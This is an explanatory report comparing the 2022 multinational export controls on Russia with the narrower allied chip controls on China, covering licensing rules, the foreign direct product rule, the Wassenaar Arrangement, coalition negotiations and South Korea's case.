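# The Global Export Control Coalition against Russia compared with allied chip controls on China

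## Export controls and how allies match them

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Most such rules cover arms and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as sensors, machine tools and computer chips. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States placed sweeping export controls on Russia, and within weeks more than thirty allied governments adopted similar ones. Together they form the Global Export Control Coalition. In October 2022 the United States acted alone in restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Netherlands and Japan matched these restrictions months later, and only in part. This difference needs an explanation because many of the same governments faced both decisions with much the same legal tools.

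### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American controls on dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters have to establish what an item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what the recipient will do with it (Code of Federal Regulations 2019).

The answer to the first question is a code number on the Commerce Control List, which sorts items by field (such as electronics, computers or aerospace) and by whether they are goods, software or technology (know-how). Ordinary commercial products not on the list fall into a catch-all class called EAR99. The other three answers can still change whether a licence is needed. A chip that a German carmaker may buy freely can need a licence if the buyer is a Russian shipyard, or if the seller knows that it will end up in a missile. Most US commercial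 exports need no licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commodity Jurisdiction*.

The United States restricts sales to particular buyers through the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other bodies that may receive controlled goods only under licence. A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on it. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

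A licence usually covers one transaction. It names the approved items and quantities, the buyer, any intermediaries and the period of validity, and it may carry conditions such as reporting duties, according to Mondaq's *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Licenses Under the Export Administration Regulations*. The licensing policy attached to a rule determines how hard a licence is to get. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application. Under a presumption of denial, they will almost certainly refuse, and a policy of denial is even stricter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) applied a policy of denial to nearly everything it covered, but kept case-by-case review for a few categories, including flight safety, humanitarian needs and sales to the Russian subsidiaries of Western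 companies.

A licence requirement can be much less restrictive than a ban. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, most of them for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The report gives a figure of 16 for the last three quarters of 2025, under President Trump. It is openly partisan about the contrast, but the figures show how much licensing can change under the same kind of list. Two allies with identical lists could therefore still allow very different quantities of exports.

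### Why one country's control is seldom enough

Christopher Casey, an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, distinguishes three purposes of export controls in *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023): denying a good to a buyer, keeping a country's own companies out of a trade, and signalling disapproval. A government can do the last two alone. It may not be able to do the first alone, because the buyer can turn to another supplier. Even where no other supplier exists, a trader in a third country can lawfully buy the controlled item and send it on.

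A country that imposes a control alone also loses sales to foreign competitors, who can spend the revenue on their next products. The Berlin research institute SWP gives the example of commercial satellites. In 1999 the United States adopted stricter controls on them than the rest of the world had, and over the following decade its share of the market fell from 73 to 25 per cent. It is less certain how much of that fall the controls caused. US government reviews blamed them for damage to the industry, but Casey notes that some analysts dispute the Defense Department's finding. He also notes that a leaky control, though weaker, still reduces the supply available to the target and may raise the price.

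### The foreign direct product rule

The United States can control some exports from other countries without its allies' consent. Ordinary US controls cover goods leaving the United States, American goods re-exported from another country, and foreign products with enough controlled American content. Morrison Foerster's *The Commerce Department Modifies "Direct Product Rule"* puts the relevant content threshold at 25 per cent at the time of the first Huawei restrictions. A chip from a Taiwanese factory may contain no American parts and so fall outside these controls, even if it was made with American machines.

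The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) closes that gap. Under it, the US licence requirement turns on how a product came into being and not on what is inside it. There are now several versions for different targets, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) gives them a common structure:

1. The product must have the right origin. Either it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. It is enough if one "major component" of the plant qualifies, which means any equipment essential to production, testing equipment included.
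2. The product must be going to a specified country, or a specified buyer must be involved.
3. In most versions, the seller must know this. Knowledge in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer it from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts.
4. If these conditions hold, the foreign product falls under US regulations. The seller must then check separately whether this particular sale needs a licence and what the licensing policy is.

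The rule is broad mostly because of its wording about plants. Modern chip factories use hundreds of machines, and a single American inspection tool on the line can bring a factory's output under the rule. This is true even if the tool was assembled outside the United States, as long as it derives from the specified American technology.

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, was the first big target of this approach. BIS put the company and dozens of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019. American firms then needed a licence to supply it, but their competitors abroad did not, which gave some US firms a reason to move production overseas to keep selling to it. Huawei also designed its own chips with American software and had them made on American equipment at foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. In May 2020 the Commerce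 Department began requiring foundries outside the United States to get a US licence before sending Huawei chips made to its specifications on American equipment, as described in the department's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. Chips already in production got 120 days' grace.

This version also left a gap, because it covered only Huawei's own designs. The company could still buy standard chips designed by others, even from the same production line. Public commenters on the rule pointed out such routes, and in August the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened it. *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) extended the license requirement to chips from any designer, whenever Huawei was a party to the sale or the chip was to go into a Huawei product. BIS refused one trade association's request to exempt older technology. License applications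 faced a presumption of denial, except that BIS reviewed those for items that could support only 4G and earlier networks case by case.

The Huawei rule had a severe effect because chip factories from Beijing to Seoul, Tokyo and Taipei use American equipment. SWP calls it a serious blow that Huawei nevertheless survived. Allies did not have to pass any laws for the rule to apply, and adopting similar controls would not have freed their companies from the US requirement, because the rule had no exemption for countries that did so.

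### A Russian order for an Asian chip

The Russia rule of 2022 did have such an exemption. To see its effect, suppose a factory in Asia makes an ordinary control chip of a type on the US list under electronics. Some of the factory's essential machines are the product of listed American technology. A distributor in Moscow orders ten thousand of the chips.

Suppose first that the factory's own government has no similar control on Russia. The chip is on the list, the machines meet the test of origin, and the delivery address shows that the manufacturer knows where the chips are going. The manufacturer therefore needs a licence from Washington, whose policy is to refuse. Sending the chips first to a circuit-board assembler in another country does not help if the manufacturer knows that the boards are for Russia, because the rule also covers the intermediate shipment. But local law permits the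 sale, and local customs officers have no grounds to stop the parcel. The control therefore depends on the company obeying American law, out of respect or fear. US officials have limited means of checking where goods end up abroad and need local authorities to help them.

If the manufacturer's government has adopted controls substantially similar to the American ones and is on the US exemption list, the special US licence requirement for foreign-made goods no longer applies. The manufacturer applies to its own ministry, which refuses the licence under national law, and customs officers can seize the parcel. The Moscow distributor gets no chips in either case, but here the manufacturer's government, rather than the US government, makes the decision and has the duty to enforce it.

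The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions Excluded Countries* (2022) explains that exporters in exempt countries may also leave out some low-level American components when they calculate whether a product has enough US content to need a licence. Despite the exemption, an American-made chip stored in an Asian warehouse would still need a US licence to go to Russia.

The arrangement also had a weak point, because the first exemption list included some countries that had promised similar controls but not yet introduced them. Until such a country did so, a chip could in principle leave it without a licence from either the US or that country. The Bureau of Industry and Security evidently thought the promise worth the risk, and one reason may have been the number of licence applications it would otherwise have to process. It expected the country-wide rule on foreign-made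 goods to add about 2,000 applications a year, compared with 350 from its new requirement for items already under US control.

The FDPR has drawbacks as a substitute for allied agreement. It works only in industries where American technology is very hard to avoid. Governments that resent it may withhold cooperation elsewhere or ignore evasion by their own companies, and SWP warns that manufacturers may "design out" American components to escape the rule. Each time one does, Washington loses some of the leverage the rule depends on.

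### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Outside of crises, allies match their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a body of 42 states founded in 1996 that agrees on common lists of arms and dual-use items. Its members then write these lists into national law, so American and European exporters start from nearly the same list of controlled items. The numbering often matches too. For example, the entry for certain encryption equipment has the code 5A002 in both the American and the European lists.

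Compliance with the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not a treaty, is voluntary. Each government decides for itself how to use the catalogue and whom to license. The Arrangement does not formally target any country, unlike CoCom, the closed Western committee that coordinated controls on the communist states during the Cold War. It is open in principle to any state that meets its conditions, and Casey points out that its members therefore have conflicting security and economic goals. Russia is a member, but China and Taiwan are not, despite Taiwan's importance in chipmaking.

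Both admission and changes to the lists require consensus, so one member can block an addition that the other 41 want. Broad membership has the advantage of leaving fewer suppliers outside the Arrangement who might undercut its members. But Russia could veto any controls against itself, and after the invasion the Arrangement largely stopped functioning for other purposes too. The allies had to work outside it on both Russia and China, through what Casey calls ad hoc coordination, meaning direct talks among a few governments with no standing institution.

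### Who supplies the chip industry

The number of governments that must agree on a control depends on what it is meant to stop. No country makes advanced chips alone. The United States supplies almost all the design software and 42 per cent of the manufacturing equipment, according to SWP. Most of the remaining equipment comes from Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML dominates lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon, and alone makes the most advanced machines for it. Japan is also a major source of the wafers and specialised chemicals used in chipmaking. Taiwan leads in manufacturing advanced processors to other companies' designs, and South Korea leads in memory chips. China produces older types of chip in large volumes and depends on foreign machines for much of the rest.

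The 2022 controls on Russia and China called for different partners. Russia's weapons makers can use ordinary electronics, which factories in dozens of countries produce and traders in still more countries resell. Advanced chipmaking equipment comes from so few countries that agreement from the Dutch and Japanese governments would close most of the market to China.

### Four measures of a match

Two countries' export controls match when they cover the same items, buyers and activities under a similar licensing policy. Few pairs of countries meet that standard exactly, so it helps to measure each part separately.

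*Speed* is the number of days from the US rule to the partner's own rule. The date a country joined the US exemption list is a poor substitute because Washington listed some governments that had only promised to issue their own rules.

*Breadth* is the number of countries that adopt matching controls. SWP includes Singapore among the 38 members of the Russia coalition, but Singapore is not among the 38 partners listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746* (2024). Twenty-seven of those partners belong to the European Union, which adopted its Russia controls as a bloc. Breadth matters less for lithography machines, where one country's controls have more effect than those of thirty others.

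*Depth* is the range of items, buyers and activities that a partner's control covers. A government might ban the sale of new chipmaking machines but let engineers keep servicing installed ones, or restrict a type of machine without naming any of the companies that the United States has blacklisted. Depth also includes licensing policy, because a partner can adopt the American licence requirement and still allow most sales by routinely granting licences.

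*Durability* is how long the match lasts. A partner has to keep and enforce its rule, and amend it when Washington adds new items or the target finds new routes around it. The match can also fail if Washington loosens its own rule or starts approving licences it used to refuse.

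## How the coalition against Russia formed

The United States and its allies negotiated most of the controls on Russia before the invasion. When the American rule took effect on 24 February 2022, it already exempted 32 partner countries, and the largest of them announced or adopted their own measures within a week. A month of detailed talks made that speed possible, though the talks alone do not explain why so many governments agreed.

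### The talks before the invasion

The United States and the EU had a new forum for such talks, the Trade and Technology Council, which they had founded in June 2021. It consisted of a series of high-level meetings and ten working groups, one of them on export controls. That group began with the modest tasks of exchanging information on licensing and enforcement, consulting on planned rules, and moving towards a common approach to sensitive dual-use technology.

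In October 2021 the two sides held an online meeting with companies, which said they preferred controls shared by many countries. The companies also worried that the reach of US rules into Europe discouraged European firms from working with American ones. Thea Kendler, then the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration, recalled in *Keynote Remarks of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) that she and her colleagues had these complaints in mind when they designed the exemption for allies.

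Talks on Russia intensified in late January 2022. Between then and the invasion, the Commerce Department held more than 50 discussions with foreign officials, according to *U.S. Casts a Global Net to Stop Shipments to Russia* (The New York Times, 2022). Matthew Borman, who had worked at the department for three decades, spoke to the European Commission almost daily. The Europeans were also considering penalties on their own initiative. An EU diplomat listed an export ban among the options as early as January, according to *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine, you're not going* (Boak, 2022), and the member states had been consulting one another for months.

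In February, Kendler and officials from the Treasury travelled to London, Brussels, Paris and Berlin, where meetings often lasted six hours. Borman spent the following week in Brussels. He and an aerospace engineer worked through spreadsheets of technical descriptions with the Commission's trade staff, who had to consult 27 member countries about which products to cut off.

The disagreements were mostly about particular goods. The Europeans wanted Russia to keep receiving parts for nuclear reactors because they feared an accident close to home. At least one country insisted on continuing its car exports. Officials also debated whether to target the Russian oil industry when energy prices were high. European companies stood to lose several billion dollars a year in sales. When the talks stalled, the American negotiators had Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo tell her counterparts by phone that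 they would not want to be the holdout once people were dying in Ukraine.

According to The New York Times, the breakthrough was a US concession on jurisdiction. Washington planned to apply the foreign direct product rule to Russia but offered to waive it for countries that adopted similar controls. Borman said that allies had long been concerned about the reach of US controls and that the waiver "was really the key piece". According to Boak, everyone had signed on before the invasion.

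Officials talked to Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and New Zealand remotely. There was reason to doubt that Japan and South Korea would join. Both had courted Russia in recent years, and the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that US partners in Asia had responded mildly when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. But two days before the invasion, American sources told *Foreign Policy* that Japan, Singapore and Taiwan supported the plan. The magazine also reported that some Asian allies feared China might copy Russia and take Taiwan by force, which may have given them their own reason to support penalties for invasion.

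The White House also threatened the controls in public. On 18 February, Daleep Singh, a deputy national security adviser, told reporters that the allies were still converging on a final package. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2022), he said unity did not require the allies' actions to be "matched to the letter", as long as they shared the principles at stake and the resolve to impose severe costs.

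The allies agreed to freeze the Russian central bank's foreign assets with hardly any preparation. American officials did not propose the freeze until the invasion had started, because they feared that Russia would move the money. Images of the bombing then persuaded the Europeans almost immediately. But a freeze is a single decision about one institution, while export controls cover long lists of products that companies and customs officers must be able to recognise. The allies could hardly have drawn up matching lists overnight out of shock alone.

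The Trade and Technology Council's contribution is less clear. Valdis Dombrovskis, a vice-president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that the response would have been slower and rougher without the trust already built there. Takayama (2022), in *International Alignments for the Export Controls on Russia*, agrees that the Council played a key role. But the officials who praised it had a stake in its success, and Japan, which was not a member, moved as quickly as the EU. The working group was only a few months old and probably helped most by introducing the officials who would need to work together in January.

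### The US rule of 24 February 2022

BIS issued its rule on the day of the invasion. Exporters now needed a licence to send Russia anything in seven of the ten categories of the Commerce Control List: electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security, sensors and lasers, navigation and avionics, marine equipment, and aerospace. Many of the most sensitive items had already needed one. The bigger change was to less advanced goods that the United States had controlled alone, for what it calls anti-terrorism reasons. Kendler counted 52 such entries, including parts for civil aircraft, many of which had previously needed no licence for Russia.

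BIS applied a policy of denial to these applications, except for safety, humanitarian and other cases that it reviewed individually. The rule fell short of an embargo. *Exceptions to U.S. curbs on Russia seen weakening impact* (Freifeld, 2022) reported exemptions for goods ranging from mobile phones to aeroplane parts, and quoted a trade lawyer who saw "a lot of carveouts". Some of these exemptions were deliberate. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Weinstein, 2022) described controls designed to let consumer goods through while keeping Western technology from the military.

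BIS treated 49 Russian military end users much more harshly. The term covers armed forces, intelligence agencies and companies that support military work. BIS moved 45 of them to the Entity List from a narrower list, added two new names, and tightened the entries for two bodies already on it, the Federal Security Service and the military intelligence directorate. Squire Patton Boggs' *The US Imposes New Export Controls On Russia and Regions Of Ukraine* lists the Ministry of Defence, the state conglomerate Rostec and the aircraft maker Tupolev among the 49. These buyers needed a licence for almost everything under US jurisdiction except food and medicine, and according to The New York Times they could not import even a pencil.

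Two new versions of the foreign direct product rule extended these restrictions to goods made abroad. The version for the whole country covered items on the control list, but not the ordinary commercial goods classed as EAR99. It applied when the seller knew that an item was going to Russia, or into listed equipment made in Russia or bound for it. The military version also covered EAR99 goods, and applied to products made with American technology from any of the list's ten categories whenever one of the named end users was a party to the deal.

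Suppose a factory in a country without an exemption made an unlisted electric motor, and the factory's essential machines were products of listed American technology. Under the February rule, it could sell the motor to a Russian dairy without a US licence, but selling it to Tupolev required approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which had a policy of refusing every such application. In early March, BIS applied the same kind of controls to Belarus, which had supported the invasion.

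### The exemption as threat and reward

The Bureau of Industry and Security's first exemption list consisted of the 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The bureau exempted them because they had announced plans for similar controls, according to its *Commerce Implements Sweeping Restrictions on Exports to Russia* (2022). Other countries had to either abide by the American restrictions on goods made with American equipment or impose similar rules, according to The Business Standard's *Shipping Russia banned goods may lead to blacklisting, US warns companies*.

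Companies would lose their Russian sales of goods made on American machines whether or not their government joined the coalition, so staying out to protect that trade was nearly pointless. A government that joined could decide on licences and interpret the rules itself, and its companies no longer had to ask a foreign regulator about these goods. This made joining easier to defend at home.

Joining the coalition required a greater sacrifice in industries that used little American technology. The US rule did not cover products made without it, so a government that banned their export gave up trade that Washington could not have stopped. The threat of the US rule was strongest for chips. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told *Foreign Policy* that American software or tools play some part in making every semiconductor on the planet. The partners' own controls also covered goods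 made without American technology, which suggests that exemption from the US rule was not their only reason for joining.

Raimondo, by contrast, said that the threat of an imminent attack on Ukraine ultimately drove the agreement and its timing. Her account is compatible with Borman's emphasis on the exemption, because the prospect of war made governments willing to give up the trade and the exemption settled whose law would apply. It is hard to tell how much each mattered, since most of the accounts come from officials describing their own success a few weeks after the event.

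The rule allowed Washington to reward partners with partial exemptions, limited to certain items, but all 38 partners in the November 2024 version of the list have full exemptions. Kendler said that when countries were unlikely to adopt similar controls, her staff explained to their governments and companies how the US rule would work on their territory.

### What the partners adopted

On 25 February, the EU adopted a package that further restricted dual-use goods and related services, as well as technology that might strengthen Russia's defence sector, and banned exports of certain goods for oil refining. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *EU Imposes Additional Sanctions on Russia and Belarus*, companies had until 27 May to carry out contracts made before 26 February that fell under the refining ban. The EU also adopted the 52 less advanced American entries, which it called an advanced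 technology list.

The EU and the United States influenced each other's controls. The EU's package of 25 February restricted refining goods, a ban that the American rule issued the day before had not added. When the EU stopped Airbus from sending aircraft and spare parts to Russia, the United States imposed similar measures on Boeing, according to the EU's ambassador in Washington.

Japan announced its main restrictions on 25 February too. They covered items from the international control lists, general-purpose goods such as integrated circuits, and oil-refining equipment. By 25 March it had named 130 entities. Takayama describes this as the first time Japan had tried to aim export controls at specific buyers. A ban on luxury goods took effect on 5 April.

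The United Kingdom started by suspending all its dual-use export licences for Russia. It also promised legislation against exports of dual-use goods and critical components such as microelectronics and navigation equipment, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). On 1 March ministers issued a series of statutory instruments (laws made under powers delegated by Parliament) that put many of the measures announced in February into effect, according to Covington's *US, UK and EU Impose Additional Sanctions and Export Controls Against Russia* (2022).

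By mid-March Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Korea had also imposed restrictions. South Korea, which had started more slowly, joined the exemption list that month. On 8 April the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland to the list. In *Commerce Announces Addition of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, and Switzerland* (2022), it argued that their controls now duplicated the effect of the US rule. It also stressed that partners contribute police and customs resources and explain the rules to their own companies.

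### Singapore, Taiwan and the countries that stayed out

Singapore imposed controls early but has never been on the exemption list. Its foreign minister announced on 28 February that it would act with like-minded countries because Russia had vetoed a resolution in the UN Security Council. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the details on 5 March in *Sanctions and Restrictions Against Russia in Response to its Invasion of Ukraine* (2022). Singapore would reject every application to send Russia military goods or dual-use items in three categories: electronics, computers, and telecommunications and information security.

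Those categories include chips, which matter most in Singapore's case. But the American rule covered four more, including sensors and aerospace, and the narrower scope of its own ban is probably why Singapore was not on the list. Its companies therefore had to comply with both their own government's ban and the US rule on foreign-made goods. News reports often counted Singapore as part of the coalition anyway. Michigan Public (2022), for example, named it as a partner alongside South Korea, Australia and Japan.

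Taiwan moved more slowly but went further. Right after the invasion, its economics minister announced a review of all exports to Russia against the Wassenaar lists, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Sanctions in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War*. On 6 April, the government published a list of 57 items it would not let companies export to Russia, including telecommunications equipment and parts for integrated circuits, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan steps up sanctions, bans select high-tech exports to Russia* (2022). The items came from the same seven fields as those in the American rule of February.

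By then the standard was shifting, and the United States soon extended its controls to all ten categories. Taiwan caught up on 4 January 2023, when it added 52 entries for nuclear goods, materials, chemicals, tools and machinery, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that BIS put Taiwan on the exemption list about seven weeks later. The sequence suggests that BIS waited for Taiwan to closely match US controls, though it had admitted the first 32 countries when some had only promised to do so.

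Taiwan joined late, but the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had already left the Russian market, as Kendler reported on 30 March 2022, a week before Taiwan published its list. TSMC's exit cut off the supply of Elbrus processors, which are widely used in Russian intelligence and military systems. The US rule applied to TSMC throughout, although the company may also have considered its reputation and the Taiwanese government's export reviews.

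Most of the world stayed out of the coalition. India, Turkey, Mexico, South Africa and Argentina all belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but none is on the exemption list. In late February a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China opposed sanctions with no basis in international law and would continue normal trade with Russia. Washington relied only on threats to get countries outside the coalition to comply. On 3 March Commerce Department officials explained the rules to 300 businesspeople in Beijing, and Raimondo warned that Washington could cut off Chinese companies that broke the rules from the American equipment and software they needed.

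### Why the counts differ

Official figures for the coalition's size differ mainly because only some include the United States and because the exemption list grew.

| Date | Added to the exemption list | Partners | With the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, United Kingdom | 32 | 33 |
| March 2022 | South Korea | 33 | 34 |
| 8 April 2022 | Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland | 37 | 38 |
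| February 2023 | Taiwan | 38 | 39 |

In one speech, Kendler gave the number of countries as both 33 and 34. Takayama counted 38 in June 2022, including the United States, and Borman (2023), in *Export Administration Regulations (EAR) Updates*, counted 39 after Taiwan was added. A count of 38 can therefore mean the whole coalition in April 2022 or, a year later, only the United States' partners, excluding the United States itself. SWP also counted 38, but it included Singapore.

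The figures also overstate the number of separate decisions behind the coalition. The 38 countries of April 2022 become 12 members if the EU is counted as one. That lower count understates the diplomacy, because the Commission still had to win the support of the EU's 27 member countries.

### A coalition without an institution

The Global Export Control Coalition has no treaty, secretariat or voting rules. Its closest equivalent to a membership list is the exemption list, an annex to a US regulation, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which countries are on it. Partners did not have to sign a common text, and each kept its own laws, exceptions and licensing office.

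Officials coordinated mainly by talking to each other. Kendler said she and Borman spoke to at least one foreign counterpart every day. Later, the export control agencies of the United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom began meeting regularly, and enforcement officials met through the G7, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Russia Export Controls Communique* (2024). The Indo-Pacific partners had no equivalent of the Trade and Technology Council. Takayama thinks this may be why the region struggled to launch its own initiatives.

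Because the coalition was informal, no member could veto a control the way Russia could in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and governments did not need to negotiate a founding document or ask parliaments to ratify it. But nobody had the authority to settle differences between national rules, and the group had no agreed purpose beyond Russia and Belarus. In August 2022 Weinstein urged Congress to build on the cooperation by creating a formal new regime with aims other than stopping the spread of weapons.

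### Speed, breadth and depth

The coalition formed very quickly. The EU acted one day after the United States, and Japan announced its restrictions the same day. British legislation took five days, and Taiwan's first list took only 41. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found that governments had imposed the measures faster than earlier UN and EU arms embargoes on Iran, North Korea and Libya, and that the coverage was broader. These counts somewhat understate the time taken, because they leave out the negotiations since January. Even so, a month or two is quick for more than thirty governments.

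The coalition included most advanced economies but few other countries. According to Kendler, the United States alone supplied about 5 per cent of Russia's imports, while the coalition as a whole supplied roughly half. President Biden estimated that the controls would cut off more than half of Russia's high-tech imports. But China, which had overtaken Germany in 2021 as the largest exporter to Russia, was not a member.

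The partners aligned closely on which items to control and how to license them. Kendler said that all 33 partners at the time had adopted a policy of denying licenses for goods on the international control lists, and that partners had also adopted the list of less advanced items. They differed more in how they restricted buyers. Some drew up their own lists of Russian companies, while others relied on financial sanctions to block the trade.

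The partners' controls differed most in their coverage of goods made abroad. Wolf had predicted before the invasion that American controls would be far broader than anything the allies could adopt, because most allies had neither the legal authority nor the experience to control such goods. The KSE Institute (2024), a research centre in Kyiv, still found significant inconsistencies between the partners' rules. It called for common exceptions, licensing procedures and criminal penalties. It also called for every partner to extend its controls abroad as the United States does, because much of what Russia was seeking came from factories in third countries that produce for coalition companies.

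## South Korea: one ally and two targets

South Korea had much the same laws and the same big exporters when it faced American controls on Russia and on China. It matched the controls on Russia within days but has not adopted comparable chip controls on China. A change of president complicates the comparison, because Yoon Suk-yeol succeeded Moon Jae-in in May 2022, between the two decisions. But Yoon wanted a closer alliance with Washington than Moon did, so the change should have made cooperation on China easier.

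### Eight days without an exemption

On 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, Moon said South Korea would join international economic sanctions. He announced no export controls, and Washington left the country off its first exemption list that day. On 28 February his government said it would ban exports to Russia of strategic items, meaning goods on the international control lists. It also halted transactions with seven major Russian banks, according to Asia News Network (2022).

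In *Smartphones, cars not subject to US export ban against Russia*, Kim Hyun-bin blamed the government's late start and called South Korea the only US ally without an exemption. That was an exaggeration, since Norway and Iceland, both NATO members, had to wait until April for theirs. But Japan and Australia were exempt, and critics in South Korea complained of cracks in the alliance and diplomatic fiascos, according to Kim Hyewon's *The Urgent Backstory of the FDPR Exception*.

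South Korea had no exemption, so its exports of chips and other listed goods to Russia fell under the US licence requirement for foreign-made products. That requirement did not cover most of what South Korean brands sold to Russian households. Samsung led the Russian market for smartphones and televisions, LG competed with it in home appliances, and Hyundai sold cars. At a meeting on 1 March, the US Commerce Department confirmed that the new restrictions did not apply to smartphones, cars, washing machines and other consumer goods unless they went to military users. Companies could also seek case-by-case approval to supply their own factories in Russia, according to The Nation Thailand's *S. Korea says mobile phones, other consumer goods not under US' export* (2022).

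The licence requirement had also barely begun to take effect. Foreign-made goods could still ship under the old rules if they were in transit by 26 March to fill actual orders, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition to the List of Countries Excluded From Certain License Requirements* (2022) explains.

Seoul nevertheless treated the exemption as urgent. Lee Eokwon, the first vice-minister of finance, flew to London on 24 February without a confirmed appointment at the US Treasury. On 28 February he rearranged his schedule in Washington and spent nearly an hour with Wally Adeyemo, the deputy Treasury secretary who oversaw sanctions. The South Korean trade ministry then worked through the technical details with the Commerce Department. On 3 March the trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, met Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, and Daleep Singh of the White House, and they agreed to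 add South Korea to the list.

The full exemption took effect on 4 March, eight days after the first list, and the two governments announced it jointly on 7 March. BIS also wanted partners whose own controls would cover goods made without American technology. *Commerce Announces the Republic of Korea's Partnership on Export Controls for Russia* (2022) gives aerospace products as an example.

Seoul won the exemption partly by promising to tighten its export controls. Its trade ministry said Washington had judged its measures to be well aligned with international standards, according to The Korea Times' *Korea wins exemption from US' expanded export restrictions on Russia*. But Lee Jun-hyung (2022), in *US Includes Korea in FDPR Exemption Countries*, reported that the government still planned to raise its controls to a level similar to that of the United States.

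The threat of US licensing helps explain why South Korea went from banning internationally listed goods to promising nearly the full set of American controls in less than a week. It cannot explain why South Korea joined the sanctions at all, because Moon had promised to take part before any exporter felt the effects. Yeo mentioned both South Korea's responsibility as a member of the international community and the relief from uncertainty for its companies.

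### Waivers for factories in China

South Korea has far more to lose in China than in Russia. China, including Hong Kong, has taken about 60 per cent of South Korea's chip exports over the past decade, according to Koh (2026), an economist at the regional research office AMRO. In *The Post-October 7 World* (2023), a collection of essays from the Washington think tank CSIS, the South Korean researcher Wonho Yeon puts chips at about a fifth of the country's total exports. Together these figures imply that chips sold to China make up roughly 12 per cent of all South Korean exports.

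South Korea's two big memory makers also manufacture in China. Samsung makes NAND flash, the memory used for storage, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM, the working memory of computers, in Wuxi, and NAND in Dalian. According to Asia Economy's *US-China Tech Competition Battlefield*, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another Washington think tank, put the share of South Korean companies' production in China at about 40 per cent. Yeon gives a lower figure of 20 per cent for the share of the industry's manufacturing capacity at all its overseas sites combined.

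The American rules of October 2022 restricted equipment for factories in China that made DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or NAND with at least 128 layers of memory cells. The rules applied to foreign-owned factories too, but Washington let Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC go on using American equipment and technicians for a year to avoid disrupting the supply of chips.

In 2023 the Commerce Department widened SK Hynix's status as a "validated end user", a buyer approved in advance to receive certain goods without individual licences. The change in effect let the company bring American equipment into its Chinese plants indefinitely, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026). Samsung received the same treatment. Washington had already asked Japan and the Netherlands for chip controls, but it did not publicly ask Seoul for them in return,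 and experts quoted by the South China Morning Post thought it unlikely to do so soon.

The second Trump administration's Commerce Department announced on 29 August 2025 that it would withdraw the waivers, and shares in both companies fell, according to Oxford Analytica's *Washington has imposed limits and restrictions on South Korean chipmakers' exports*. The department called the waivers a "Biden-era loophole", according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). At the end of the year it replaced them with annual licences that allow limited quantities of equipment for keeping the plants running, but none for upgrading or expanding them. The companies must predict each year's needs in advance, and an urgent repair could still be delayed, according to IBTimes UK's *US Quietly Greenlights Samsung and SK Hynix to Ship Chip Tools*.

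Yeon explained in 2023 that a freeze on upgrades would be very damaging because memory chips sell only if they are up to date, while older logic chips, which process data, still sell. He thought that in the worst case the South Korean plants would have to leave China within three to five years, when they needed new equipment. Licences that cover only upkeep may therefore just delay their closure.

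SK Hynix ran into the limit in 2026, when it wanted to install American equipment in an empty cleanroom (a dust-free production hall) at Dalian. The extra revenue would help its subsidiary Solidigm build two factories in New York State for about $45 billion. Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August and argued that filling an existing room was different from building a new plant. But Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, opposed any equipment for upgrades or expansion in China. By early December Washington had not granted the licences and Solidigm had scrapped the New York project, according to Lee Min-hyung (2026) in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*.

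### High-bandwidth memory and Seoul's own rules

In December 2024 Washington restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, stacked DRAM chips that feed data quickly to AI processors. A wider foreign direct product rule extended the restriction to South Korean memory and chipmaking equipment, even when shipped from South Korea. Allen and Goldston (2025), also writing for CSIS, noted that Seoul might later earn an exemption by adopting controls equivalent to American ones. Japan and the Netherlands, which had already aligned their equipment controls, were exempt immediately, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

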